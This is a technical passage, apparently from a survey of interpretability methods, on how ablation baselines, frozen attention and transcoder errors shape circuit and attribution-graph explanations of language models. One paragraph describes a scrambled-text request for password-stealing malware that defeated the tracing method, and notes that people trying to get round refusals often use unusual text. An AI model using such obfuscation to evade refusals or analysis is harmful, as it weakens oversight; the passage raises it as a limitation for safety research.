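Even with the same prompts, results can depend on how the researcher ablates the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-evaluated the known circuit for indirect object identification. They measured faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference between the two names, as a percentage of the full model's. The original researchers had reported 87% after replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with their averages over three-name prompts.

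| Change to the evaluation | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate individual connections instead of whole components | Higher, with a median well over 100% in the version closest to the original hypothesis |
| Use activations from one other prompt instead of averages | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole components |
| Ablate at every token position, not only at specified ones | Lower |
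| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt before averaging | Higher |

The last change can alter the conclusion. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Dividing the totals gives 4.5 / 5 = 90%, while averaging the separate percentages, 75% and 150%, gives 112.5%.

A model with a known algorithm shows why no ablation is simply the right one. Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer compiled from a program rather than trained. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". The model uses one of its connections only to get each token's position. Zero ablation erases this information, so by that test the connection belongs in the circuit. Token positions are the same in every input, so replacing the activation with its value on another input changes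 nothing that matters, and that test leaves the connection out.

In an earlier study, three circuit-finding algorithms appeared to make mistakes on this model because the researchers used one kind of ablation to search and the other to define the correct circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind for both, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

Miller and colleagues write that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". For indirect object identification, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the model's decision to output a name, and mean ablation if it should cover only the choice between names. This supports Ferrando and Voita's observation that patching results vary with the comparison, but it suggests a different remedy. A researcher can state the question, choose the ablation that fits it, and report both. The same advice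 applies to information flow routes, because comparing with the zero vector is also a choice.

### A benchmark with fixed contrasts

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) build this idea into *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They write that the counterfactual input "defines the task to a large extent". For instance, if this input replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name rather than simply producing the right name. They therefore fix the counterfactual inputs for every prompt so that all methods are tested on the same task.

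Each method selects circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. Everything outside a circuit is replaced with its activation on the contrasting prompt, and faithfulness is then measured, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model. A method's score is the average gap between its circuits' faithfulness and 1, so lower is better. The table compares information flow routes with attribution patching applied to connections, using either average activations or a second prompt.

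| Task and model | Random circuit | Information flow routes | Attribution patching, averages | Attribution patching, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Indirect objects, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

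The routes usually beat random circuits, but not in the second and fourth rows. However, the test favours methods that use contrasts. It keeps everything the two prompts share, so including generic components uses up connections without any benefit. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that circuits found with contrasting prompts have an advantage because the evaluation resembles the search. The image tests in the section on integrated gradients had a similar problem, because blurring the removed pixels favoured a blurred baseline.

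This advantage probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Attribution patching with averages doesn't use the benchmark's contrasting prompts either, yet it beats the routes in every row. On indirect objects in Llama 3.1 8B, it scores 0.04, compared with 0.83 for the routes.

Mueller and colleagues also ran a test that needs no ablation for scoring. They trained a model to contain a known circuit and checked whether each method ranked the circuit's connections above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings scored 0.44. Information flow routes scored 0.71, close to the 0.73 of attribution patching with a second prompt. The routes can therefore recover much of a circuit in at least one small model, even though they isolate contrasts poorly in larger ones.

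### An average token as the rival

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) presents a more recent tracer, released as UnpackLM. Like information flow routes, it needs one forward pass and no interventions, but it explains the logit of a particular token and gives negative as well as positive credit. It also traces what determined the attention weights.

A model computes each token's logit as the dot product of the final residual vector and that token's *unembedding* vector. Before assigning credit, UnpackLM subtracts the average unembedding over the whole vocabulary from the chosen token's unembedding. A component's credit is therefore its contribution to the chosen token's logit minus its average contribution to all logits.

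For example, take a vocabulary of three tokens and a component that adds 5 to "Mary", 5 to "John" and −1 to "the". The average is 3, so the component gets 2 units of credit for "Mary". A component that adds 5 to every token gets none, which is correct because it doesn't change the prediction.

Chen and colleagues call this reference the "uniform baseline". In the terms used earlier, the rival output is the average token. This comparison can mislead because most tokens in a vocabulary have almost no chance of coming next. A component that lowers the logits of thousands of these tokens reduces the average and gets credit for "Mary", even if the probability of "Mary" barely changes. For indirect object identification, Chen and colleagues replace the average with the unembedding of the other name. The credit then explains why the model scored "Mary" above "John", as in Nanda's metric.

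UnpackLM also compares components with zero when it passes credit backwards. It leaves out biases and mostly divides credit in proportion to what each earlier component contributed. If two components add 3 and 1 to an attention score of 4, they get three quarters and one quarter of the credit that passes through it. But an attention score has no natural zero, because adding the same amount to every position's score leaves the attention weights unchanged. A component that adds 3 to every score can therefore get credit without affecting where the head attends.

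On 100 indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 Small, the best variant of UnpackLM gave the most credit to the correct name 97% of the time. The other five variants did so between 1% and 64% of the time, partly because some credit went to the marker at the start of the text. Chen and colleagues say that the method shows what the model computed, not what it would compute if something changed.

They also tested whether the tracer detects how the model suppresses the repeated name. They traced the repeated name's logit against the correct name's, and the second mention of the repeated name received 7.3% of the positive credit. That figure is hard to interpret on its own, so they ran control prompts with three different names. In these prompts, the name in the same position received 23.9% of the credit when they traced that name and 8.7% when they traced an unrelated one. The repetition had removed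 almost all the credit that a name normally gets for promoting itself. UnpackLM computed each attribution from a single prompt, but only the comparison with the control prompts revealed the suppression.

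## Attribution graphs and the zero activation

Information flow routes keep each feed-forward layer's output as a single vector, so they can show that a layer mattered but not what it computed. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, divides that output into features and draws an *attribution graph* for one prompt. Most of the graph's nodes are features, and its edges give the linear effect of each feature on later features and on the model's output. Although the user supplies no contrast, the method compares every active feature with an activation of zero.

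### From a prompt to a graph

The paper's first example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which a research model with 18 layers completes as "DAG". Building the graph takes six steps:

1. Train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a sparse substitute for the model's feed-forward layers. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the reconstructed output of that layer and all later ones. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes active features.
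2. Put the reconstructed outputs in place of the real feed-forward outputs. The result is the *replacement model*.
3. Run the original model on the prompt and record how far each reconstruction is from the real output. Add these errors back as constants, and freeze the attention patterns and normalization divisors (the subject of the next section). The result is the *local replacement model*.
4. Create a node for each token of the prompt, each active feature, each error and each of the likely next tokens.
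5. Connect the nodes. An edge from a feature is its activation multiplied by a weight, which sums all the linear routes from that feature to the target.
6. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

Researchers then label each feature by reading texts that activate it, and group features with similar roles. In the example, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" promote features for saying D, A and G in the right positions, and these promote a "say DAG" feature.

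On the prompt it was built for, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original model. This match is not evidence that the transcoder is good, because a transcoder with no active features would match just as well. The errors added in step 3 would then supply the entire output.

The pruning algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge, then rescales each node's incoming edges so that they add up to 1. Multiplying these shares along a path gives the path's strength, and adding up the strengths of all paths from a node to the logits gives the node's *influence*. The default setting keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total influence, which typically removes nine nodes out of ten. For another acronym prompt, the graph had 236 nodes at the loosest setting, 55 at the default and 27 at the strictest. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds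 arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the graphs readable.

### What an edge measures

A feature first computes a weighted sum of its inputs, called its *pre-activation*, and is active only if this sum exceeds a threshold. In the local replacement model, the pre-activation h of a target feature is

h = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

where each a is the activation of a source feature and each w is the weight connecting it to the target. (Tokens and errors add similar terms.) If we set a₁ to zero and hold everything else fixed, the first term disappears and h falls by a₁w₁. That is exactly the edge from the first source. With some other baseline b, the edge would be (a₁ − b) × w₁, so activation times weight is the special case b = 0.

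Suppose source A has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5, and source B has an activation of 1 and a weight of −1. On average text, A's activation is 1.8 and B's is 0.

| Source | Activation × weight | Edge against zero | Edge against the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 1.5 | 3 | 0.3 |
| B | 1 × (−1) | −1 | −1 |
| Total | | 2 | −0.7 |

A has the larger effect in the third column and B in the fourth. The edges against zero explain why h is 2 rather than 0, and those against the average explain why h is 2 rather than 2.7, its value when both sources are at their averages. A is nearly as active as usual, so this prompt stands out because B is active and lowers h.

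The choice of baseline also affects pruning. A supplies 75% of the target's input and B 25% when measured against zero, but 23% and 77% when measured against the average. A strict threshold could therefore remove B from the zero-baseline graph and A from the average-baseline graph.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source library that builds these graphs. It defines a feature's total effect as the change in the model's performance if the feature "were set to 0", which makes the baseline explicit. An edge measures only the direct part of this effect. Setting "Digital" to zero would normally weaken the "say D" features as well, but the edge from "Digital" to the output is calculated with those features held at their actual values. The effect that passes through them appears as a separate path in the graph.

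An edge also describes the target's pre-activation, which can change more than its activation does. If the target's threshold is 0, its activation in the example is 2. Without A, h would be −1 and the activation would be 0, a drop of 2, although the edge is 3.

As with gradient times input, biases leave a remainder unless they also count as sources. The transcoders in *circuit-tracer* add a learned bias to each weighted sum. The method in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), which Ameisen and colleagues extend, includes the constant bias vectors among its starting nodes.

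### When zero means absence

Zero is easier to defend here than it was for pixels, because most features are usually off. In the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, about 88 of 10 million features are active on an average token, so the average feature is off more than 99.999% of the time. If a feature responds to the word "Digital", we would also expect its activation to be zero if the word were missing. For most features, the average activation over ordinary text is very close to zero, so the two columns of the table would almost agree.

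This defence is weaker when the user has a narrower question. A "this is a math problem" feature may be off in most texts but on in every addition prompt. Comparing it with zero helps to explain why the model is doing arithmetic at all, but not why it answers 95 rather than 94. Ameisen and colleagues often omit such features from their simplified diagrams as "boring" but necessary. They suggest that a more principled approach might exclude features present in every prompt of a family. That would be a contrast between prompts, without requiring anyone to write a matched pair.

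A second difficulty is that one concept can be spread over several features. Three features in the acronym graph respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. Setting one of them to zero doesn't remove the concept, because the other two still represent it. Ameisen and colleagues also looked for a general "say 'during'" feature, using 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with that word, and found no feature active on all of them. They work around this by grouping related features by hand into *supernodes* and changing the whole group at once.

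The defence is weakest for units that are rarely off. Ameisen and colleagues say that researchers could build the same kind of graph from raw neurons, but Hanna and colleagues point out that neurons are often non-zero, which makes it hard to tell when one is really active. If a neuron's activation is usually 1.8, a value of 2 is unremarkable, and an edge measured against zero mainly credits the neuron for its usual activation.

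That defence of the zero baseline doesn't apply to nodes that aren't features. The edge from a token compares its embedding with a vector of zeros, which isn't the embedding of any token. The edge from an error compares the model with one in which the transcoder's reconstruction was perfect at that point. Depending on the node, zero in a single graph can therefore mean that a feature is off, that a token's embedding is all zeros, or that a reconstruction has no error.

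### Comparing one word with others

The edges into a logit also depend on what the logit is compared with, because a feature that raises every logit equally doesn't affect the prediction. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses *circuit-tracer* and describes the algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues in an appendix. For each logit node, the algorithm subtracts the average unembedding vector from the token's, as UnpackLM does, so a feature that raises every logit equally gets an edge of zero.

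This answers the question "why this word rather than an average one?" Kayo Yin and Graham Neubig proposed a narrower question in 2022, namely why a language model predicts one word rather than a particular alternative. The prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" shows the difference. In the graph for this prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found "say a sport" features that promote basketball, football and other sports. They also found features related to basketball, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". With invented numbers, and assuming that neither group changes the average logit, the credit could be:

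| Feature group | Effect on "basketball" | Effect on "football" | Credit against the average token | Credit against "football" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say a sport | +4 | +4 | 4 | 0 |
| Basketball | +3 | −1 | 3 | 4 |

The "say a sport" group is the more important one when the baseline is the average token, and its attribution is zero when the baseline is "football". Both results are useful, but someone who wants to know how the model retrieved Jordan's sport needs the last column.

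By default, *circuit-tracer* attributes from the logits of the 10 most likely tokens, or fewer if a smaller number accounts for 95% of the probability. The influence scores used in pruning weight each of these tokens by its probability, so a feature that supports all the likely answers can score highly even if it doesn't help to choose between them. (ADAG's sum of the highest logits has a similar effect.) Users can instead attribute from the difference between two logits to find features that favor one token over the other. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which compares graphs from before and after researchers edit a fact stored in a model, starts from a single target logit so that the shares in the two graphs are comparable.

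Hanna and Ameisen ran into this problem when they studied whether models plan ahead. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that has already planned the word "accountant" should output "an". Hanna and Ameisen found features for the planned word in the Qwen-3 models, but only a small share of the influence on the output passed through them. They suspect that much of the rest passed through features that activate when an article is needed and raise the logits of both "a" and "an". Attributing the difference between the two logits would give these features less credit.

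### Causes with no origin

An *error node* represents the part of a feed-forward layer's output that the transcoder failed to reconstruct. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a backward search stops when it reaches one. The error has causes in the real model, since the layer computed its output from the prompt, but the graph does not include them.

Errors can hide the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing malware with scrambled, randomly capitalised letters, and the model refused. In the graph, features related to refusal were active at the start of the reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request as harmful. They don't find this surprising, because such text is very different from typical prompts and the transcoder probably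 reconstructs it badly. The limitation matters for safety research because people who try to get around a model's refusals often use unusual text.

Two scores measure how much of a graph avoids errors. The *completeness score* is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features and tokens rather than errors. (It is unrelated to the completeness that integrated gradients satisfies.) The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens. Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for a prompt about telephone interviews with patent examiners, and compare their method with ordinary transcoders that each write to a single layer:

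| Transcoder | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The replacement score is lower because losses compound along a path. If each node receives 80% of its input from features or tokens, a two-step path retains 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the influence. At 78% per step, a four-step path retains 37%. Path length probably accounts for much of the gap between the two rows. For a different prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Even in the graph with the higher replacement score, 39% of the influence starts at error nodes.

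Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report higher scores in *CLT-Forge*, with a completeness score of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 for transcoders they trained on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The models and prompts differ, so the higher scores don't necessarily mean that their transcoders are better. They also tried training directly for a high replacement score, but the results were unstable.

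Holding the errors constant can also make the graph's predictions wrong. Suppose a layer outputs 10 and the transcoder reconstructs 8 of it, leaving an error of 2. If we change an earlier feature, the transcoder's part may fall to 4 while the real output falls to 5. The true error is now 1, but the local replacement model still adds 2 and predicts 6. Such predictions become less reliable as a layer depends more on its error term.

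### Testing the graphs

The strictest test uses the replacement model without any error correction. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy cases by testing only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. A single bad reconstruction can make the final prediction wrong, so many of the individual steps may still be right, but the match rate shows that the transcoder alone is not a reliable substitute for the model.

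Attribution graphs use the corrected version, so Ameisen and colleagues also tested them by intervention. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured how much the activations of later features changed. These changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influence value for each pair of features. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 when they agree perfectly. In the three examples they plotted, few pairs had a large influence but no effect, or a small influence but a large effect.

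This is good evidence that the graphs capture something about the original model, but the test is easier to pass than it sounds. It ignores signs, so a feature counts as correctly ranked even if it suppresses a target that it should promote. The researchers also froze the attention patterns during the interventions. As they point out, this nearly guarantees that an experiment will confirm the direct edges, because both use the same fixed weights. The real test is whether indirect effects, such as the effect of A on C through B, match the graph. The ablations also use the graph's own baseline of zero, so, like the pixel-removal tests, they can't show whether zero is the right baseline.

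In their case studies, the researchers often had to set activations below zero to change the model's answer. For the acronym prompt, they reversed the sign of each feature's activation in a group. If an activation of 2 becomes −2, the direct effect is twice the edge. Hanna and colleagues used even larger changes in the small model Gemma-2 2B, which also answers the Dallas question with "Austin". They multiplied the activations of its "Texas" features by −4, which corresponds to five times the edge. They also added "California" features, found with a second prompt about Oakland, at 10 times their original strength. "Sacramento" then became the most likely answer, with a probability of 30%. This confirms that the features influence which state's capital the model names, but not that their influence is as strong as the graph shows. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they need such large changes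 because their interventions capture the model's mechanisms incompletely.

Hanna and Ameisen tested zero directly. When they set the planning features to zero, the models became less likely to choose "an" correctly, and multiplying the features by 5 made correct answers more likely in cases where the models had failed. Neither change had much effect on prompts that called for "a", the more common article. The effects were much weaker when they held all the other features fixed, leaving only direct effects. The planned word therefore seems to act largely through other features, such as those for saying "a" or "an", and a useful graph has to represent these indirect effects correctly.

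The local replacement model predicts the original model's responses less accurately over more layers. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes to both models and compared the results layer by layer. One layer after a change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged much more than their directions. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on direction, even though they reproduce the model's outputs better. A graph is therefore more reliable for showing which features promote which over a few layers than for measuring how much a feature near the input contributes to the final answer.

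A test on a related kind of graph found a similar decline over longer texts. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) builds graphs from sparse autoencoders and checks the 40 strongest edges between layers in each of 300 conversations. The edges had the same sign as the measured effects in nearly 100% of cases on average, and in at least 95% for every graph. The correlation between edge weights and effects was substantial but fell as conversations grew from two turns to six. These edges are gradient-based approximations, so the result supports the general approach but doesn't validate cross-layer transcoders.

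### Transcoders that compute differently

A transcoder can reproduce a layer's output without computing it the same way. A research note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability, demonstrates this with a layer that computes the absolute value of a number. Two neurons are enough, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

A substitute could go wrong if, for example, the training data contained only the inputs 5 and −2. A transcoder could then learn the function 5 × ReLU(x − 4) + 2 × ReLU(−x − 1), which gives the correct outputs, 5 and 2. Its features detect the two training examples rather than the sign of the number, and at x = −3 it outputs 4 instead of 3. Measuring its accuracy on the training data wouldn't reveal the difference. Ameisen and colleagues hope that the far greater variety of real training data reduces the problem, but they accept that accurate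 reconstruction doesn't guarantee the same mechanism.

Cross-layer transcoders have a further weakness, because their features can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a small model that computes logical functions in a known way. The transcoders sometimes replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same output. For example, suppose the first layer checks whether x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and whether x₃ and x₄ are both 1, and the second layer combines the two results. A single transcoder feature, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3), could read all four inputs at the first layer and write the answer directly to the second layer's output. The graph would then show one step from the inputs to the answer, without the intermediate results.

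The usual sparsity penalty can encourage such shortcuts, because one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than three. A LessWrong post on the same work adds preliminary evidence that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes lead to very different explanations of the same behaviour in real language models. Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph collapsed into the first layer. They also observed Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other over several layers, an interaction the cross-layer graph did not show. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may leave out steps that the model takes.

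The ablation test with the correlation of 0.72 could miss this kind of omission because the researchers held the feed-forward outputs fixed for two layers after the ablated feature. If they ablated the first intermediate result in the four-input example, the second layer's output would keep its original value, so the missing dependence wouldn't show up. Letting the next layer respond could reveal it, as could comparing the graph with one built from per-layer transcoders.

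## Frozen attention and normalization

The edges of an attribution graph are linear because the method freezes the attention patterns and the divisors used in normalization. An edge therefore compares the actual run with one in which a feature is set to zero but the attention weights and divisors keep their values from the actual run. Ordinary prompts rarely produce such a run, because changing one feature usually shifts attention and normalization too.

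Ameisen and colleagues describe freezing as a standard way to separate two tasks, explaining what a model does given its attention patterns and explaining why it has those patterns. Their graphs leave out the second explanation. This makes little difference for many prompts, but for some it omits the most important step.

### A feature that redirects attention

An attention head computes a *score* for each position it can read from. The score depends on a *query*, computed from the residual stream at the current position, and a *key*, computed from the stream at the position being scored. The *softmax* function turns the scores into weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

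Suppose a head reads from two tokens, one with a value of 1 and the other with a value of 0. Their scores are equal, so each has a weight of 0.5 and the head outputs 0.5. A feature at the current position then changes the query, adding 2.2 to the score of the token with value 1. That token's weight rises to 0.9, and so does the output.

The frozen graph keeps the weight at 0.9 and assigns all 0.9 units of credit to the token. The query feature gets no credit, although removing it would lower the output by 0.4.

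Unfreezing the attention and using gradients would only partly solve this. Softmax flattens as a weight approaches 1, and at a weight of 0.9 its slope is 0.09 per unit of score. Multiplying that slope by the feature's score contribution of 2.2 gives the feature a credit of about 0.2, half its actual effect.

The acronym prompt from the previous section, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", may contain a real example. The word "National" has hardly any influence in its graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph can't show.

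### A component that changes the divisor

Normalization can hide a component in a similar way. Suppose the residual stream has 3 units along the output direction, and a component adds 4 units at right angles to it. Normalization divides by the stream's length, which is 5, so the output is 3/5 = 0.6. Removing the component reduces the length to 3 and raises the output to 1. The component suppresses the output by 0.4, but the frozen graph assigns it zero attribution because it adds nothing along the output direction.

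A good reason to freeze the divisor is that gradient times input otherwise always adds up to zero, because doubling the whole vector leaves the normalized output unchanged. In the example, the 3 would get 0.384 and the 4 would get −0.384. Freezing the divisor at 5 gives them 0.6 and 0, which add up to the output but leave out the 4's suppression of it.

Training may have favoured this kind of suppression. The residual stream grows exponentially in length from layer to layer in many models, including the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied. They cite a conjecture by Heimersheim and Turner that this growth makes room for new information. A layer can write new information at a larger scale, which increases the divisor and shrinks everything already there, so it doesn't have to erase old information by writing its negative. A graph with frozen divisors would show the new information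 but not its effect on the old.

Freezing also distorts the size of effects that the graph does show. If the 3 in the example doubles to 6, the frozen graph predicts an output of 6/5 = 1.2. The real length rises to about 7.2, so the real output is 0.83. The predicted increase is 0.6, while the real increase is 0.23.

### "Aunt Sally" and the multiple-choice question

Ameisen and colleagues give two prompts whose graphs are uninformative because they omit attention. One is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to features for saying "Sally" and to the output, so it shows that the model copied the name but not why it copied from that position.

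The likely explanation is *induction*, in which a head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies it. Here the current token is "Aunt", so the head attends to "Sally", which followed "Aunt" earlier in the prompt. Researchers had already worked out this mechanism in much smaller models, so Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method could be seen as a step backwards in this respect.

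The other prompt asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers "B". The graph traces this answer to the "B" token and a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers later found three features that appear to be active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features were important. They suspected that the features draw attention to the right option, but couldn't test this with their graphs.

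In both cases the edges are correct for the comparison they are based on. If the "Sally" features were off and the model still attended to that position, it would have no name to copy. But most users want to know why the model chose this name or option over the others, which depends on what directed its attention.

Hanna and Ameisen found another case when they studied how Qwen-3 models write rhyming couplets. In a couplet whose lines end with "stayed" and "laid", they report that features detecting the approaching end of the second line make the model attend to the end of the first, and that attention then brings features for the rhyme into the second line. The graph's edges can represent the transfer of the rhyme but not what made the model attend to the first line, so they tested that step separately.

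### Tests that freeze attention too

An intervention can reveal an effect missing from the graph only if it allows that effect to occur. In the two-token example, the graph predicts that removing the query feature will change nothing. If we remove the feature but hold the attention weights at 0.9, the output stays at 0.9 and the prediction appears to be confirmed. The output falls to 0.5 only if we let the model recompute its attention.

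Most of Ameisen and colleagues' tests from the previous section hold attention fixed:

| Test | Attention during the test | Can it reveal missing effects on attention? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing groups of features in the case studies | Frozen | No |
| Ablating each feature and measuring later features | Frozen | No |
| Making the same change in the original and local replacement models | Frozen in both | No |
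| Matching the next token with transcoders in place of the feed-forward layers | Recomputed | No, because it tests the transcoders rather than the graph's edges |

Freezing attention is reasonable for checking whether a graph correctly describes what happens under fixed attention. But a graph could pass this check even if it left out the main causes of the output, or even the whole reason for an answer.

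The third test is more informative about normalization. The local replacement model's responses differ from the original model's much more in size than in direction, and the example with 1.2 and 0.83 shows the same pattern. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the replacement model's frozen divisors cause this, but they didn't isolate the divisors' effect, so transcoder errors could account for part of the difference.

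### Dividing an attention score

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends attribution graphs with *QK (query-key) attributions*. These rely on attention scores being *bilinear*, meaning that each score is linear in the query-side vector when the key-side vector is fixed, and vice versa.

The method writes the residual stream at each of the two positions as a sum of parts. Most parts are active features, each with its vector multiplied by its activation. The others are a constant bias and a reconstruction error. If the parts are uᵢ on the query side and vⱼ on the key side, and W is the head's combined query and key matrix, then

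score = (Σᵢ uᵢ)ᵀ W (Σⱼ vⱼ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢᵀ W vⱼ

Each term belongs to a pair, one part from each position. With invented numbers, the score on "Sally" might divide as follows:

| Query side | Key side: name of an aunt or uncle | Key side: any name |
|---|---|---|
| Name of an aunt or uncle | 3 | 0 |
| Bias | 0 | 1 |

The score is 4. Giving credit to pairs avoids having to divide a product between its factors, the problem that led gradient times input to count the product of 2 and 3 twice. The disadvantage is the number of terms, since 100 features at each position make 10,000 pairs.

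QK attributions still use a baseline of zero, since a pair's term disappears if either of its features is off. They also don't fully solve the problem of normalization. If the model normalizes the residual stream before computing queries and keys, Kamath and colleagues replace that step with a linear approximation.

Researchers also need to know which heads to examine. An edge between two transcoder features can pass through a chain of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues therefore train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between adjacent layers, so each edge can pass through several heads in parallel but not through a chain of them. They calculate each head's share of the edge, called its *head loading*, by multiplying the source and target activations, the effect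 of the head's value and output weights, and the attention weight on the prompt. With this setup, however, edges that pass through feed-forward layers are no longer linear and may describe the model's behaviour only very close to the prompt.

### What directs attention to the answer

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carry "Sally" to the end of the text attend to names in general, and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. The first "Sally" token has the aunt-or-uncle feature because other heads have already copied information to it from "Aunt". Those heads attend from first names to the titles in front of them.

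Kamath and colleagues tested this by changing the aunt-or-uncle features on "Sally" only where selected heads compute their attention scores. The information the heads copy from "Sally" stayed the same, so the experiment isolated the effect the original graph had left out. With the features removed, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. To get this effect, they had to change roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. They needed fewer than half as many when they froze attention in the remaining heads, probably because those heads otherwise compensate.

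Keeping the pairs separate shows which features match each other, which a list with one number per feature would not. For example, when the prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". A "Mary" feature at the end of the prompt matches a "token after Mary" feature on "Sue", and the aunt-or-uncle features at the two positions match each other. The mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with the aunt-or-uncle feature, contribute little.

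For the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads generally tend to attend to "correct answer" features because of the query-side bias. This tendency is stronger when other features indicate that the model needs to choose an option. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B, and in further experiments also added them to A or C. The model's answer changed with these features, which supports the mechanism that couldn't be tested with the earlier graph.

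The "correct answer" features seem to depend on features for the end of World War II, both in the question and on the token "1945". But error nodes hide most of what comes from other positions, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model identifies 1945 as correct.

Two questions about bananas show even more clearly what frozen attention hides. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The graph traces the "Yes" back to a feature for plausible properties and the "No" to a feature for discordant statements. Both features receive strong input from the "banana" token, and the differences between those inputs don't explain why the answers differ.

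Different heads carry the information in the two cases. One set attends from the colour to "banana" when they match, and another set does so when they don't. The colour therefore determines the answer largely by selecting which heads attend to "banana". To test this, Kamath and colleagues ran the yellow prompt but changed these heads' queries, suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one. Attention shifted from the match heads to the mismatch heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Comparing the two prompts helped them find this mechanism, even though their method can trace each prompt on its own.

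### Why a score is not a weight

QK attributions divide one position's score among features, but the attention that position receives also depends on the scores of the other positions. Suppose two tokens both have a score of 3, so each has a weight of 0.5. A feature that adds 2 to both scores is credited with 2 at each position but changes neither weight. A feature that lowers the second token's score by 2 raises the first token's weight to 0.88, but it doesn't appear in the first token's score.

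Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their method computes attributions, including negative ones, for every position, so it provides the necessary information. But they have no automatic way to find the important cases of suppression and rely on manual inspection. Answering "why this token rather than that one?" requires subtracting one score from another, and someone has to choose the token to compare against.

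Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, choose the average of all the other tokens. Their method, *attention-causal communication* (ACC), explains what they call relative attention. If Sⱼ is the score of token j and the head can attend to d tokens, the relative attention on token s is

cₛ = Sₛ − (1/(d − 1)) × Σⱼ≠ₛ Sⱼ

Adding the same amount to every score has no effect because it cancels out, which solves one of the problems above. The formula is also linear, so its total can be divided exactly among the model's earlier components. ACC then searches for a small set of components, and a small set of directions they write in, that together account for the total.

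However, the average weights every other token equally, including those that would receive almost no attention. UnpackLM has the same problem when it compares a word with the average token in the vocabulary.

### ACC++ and uniform attention

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, replace this average with the attention weight itself. Their method, ACC++, first uses the singular value decomposition described earlier to split the head's combined query and key matrix into pairs of directions, one on the query side and one on the key side. A *signal* is what one earlier component writes along one of these directions.

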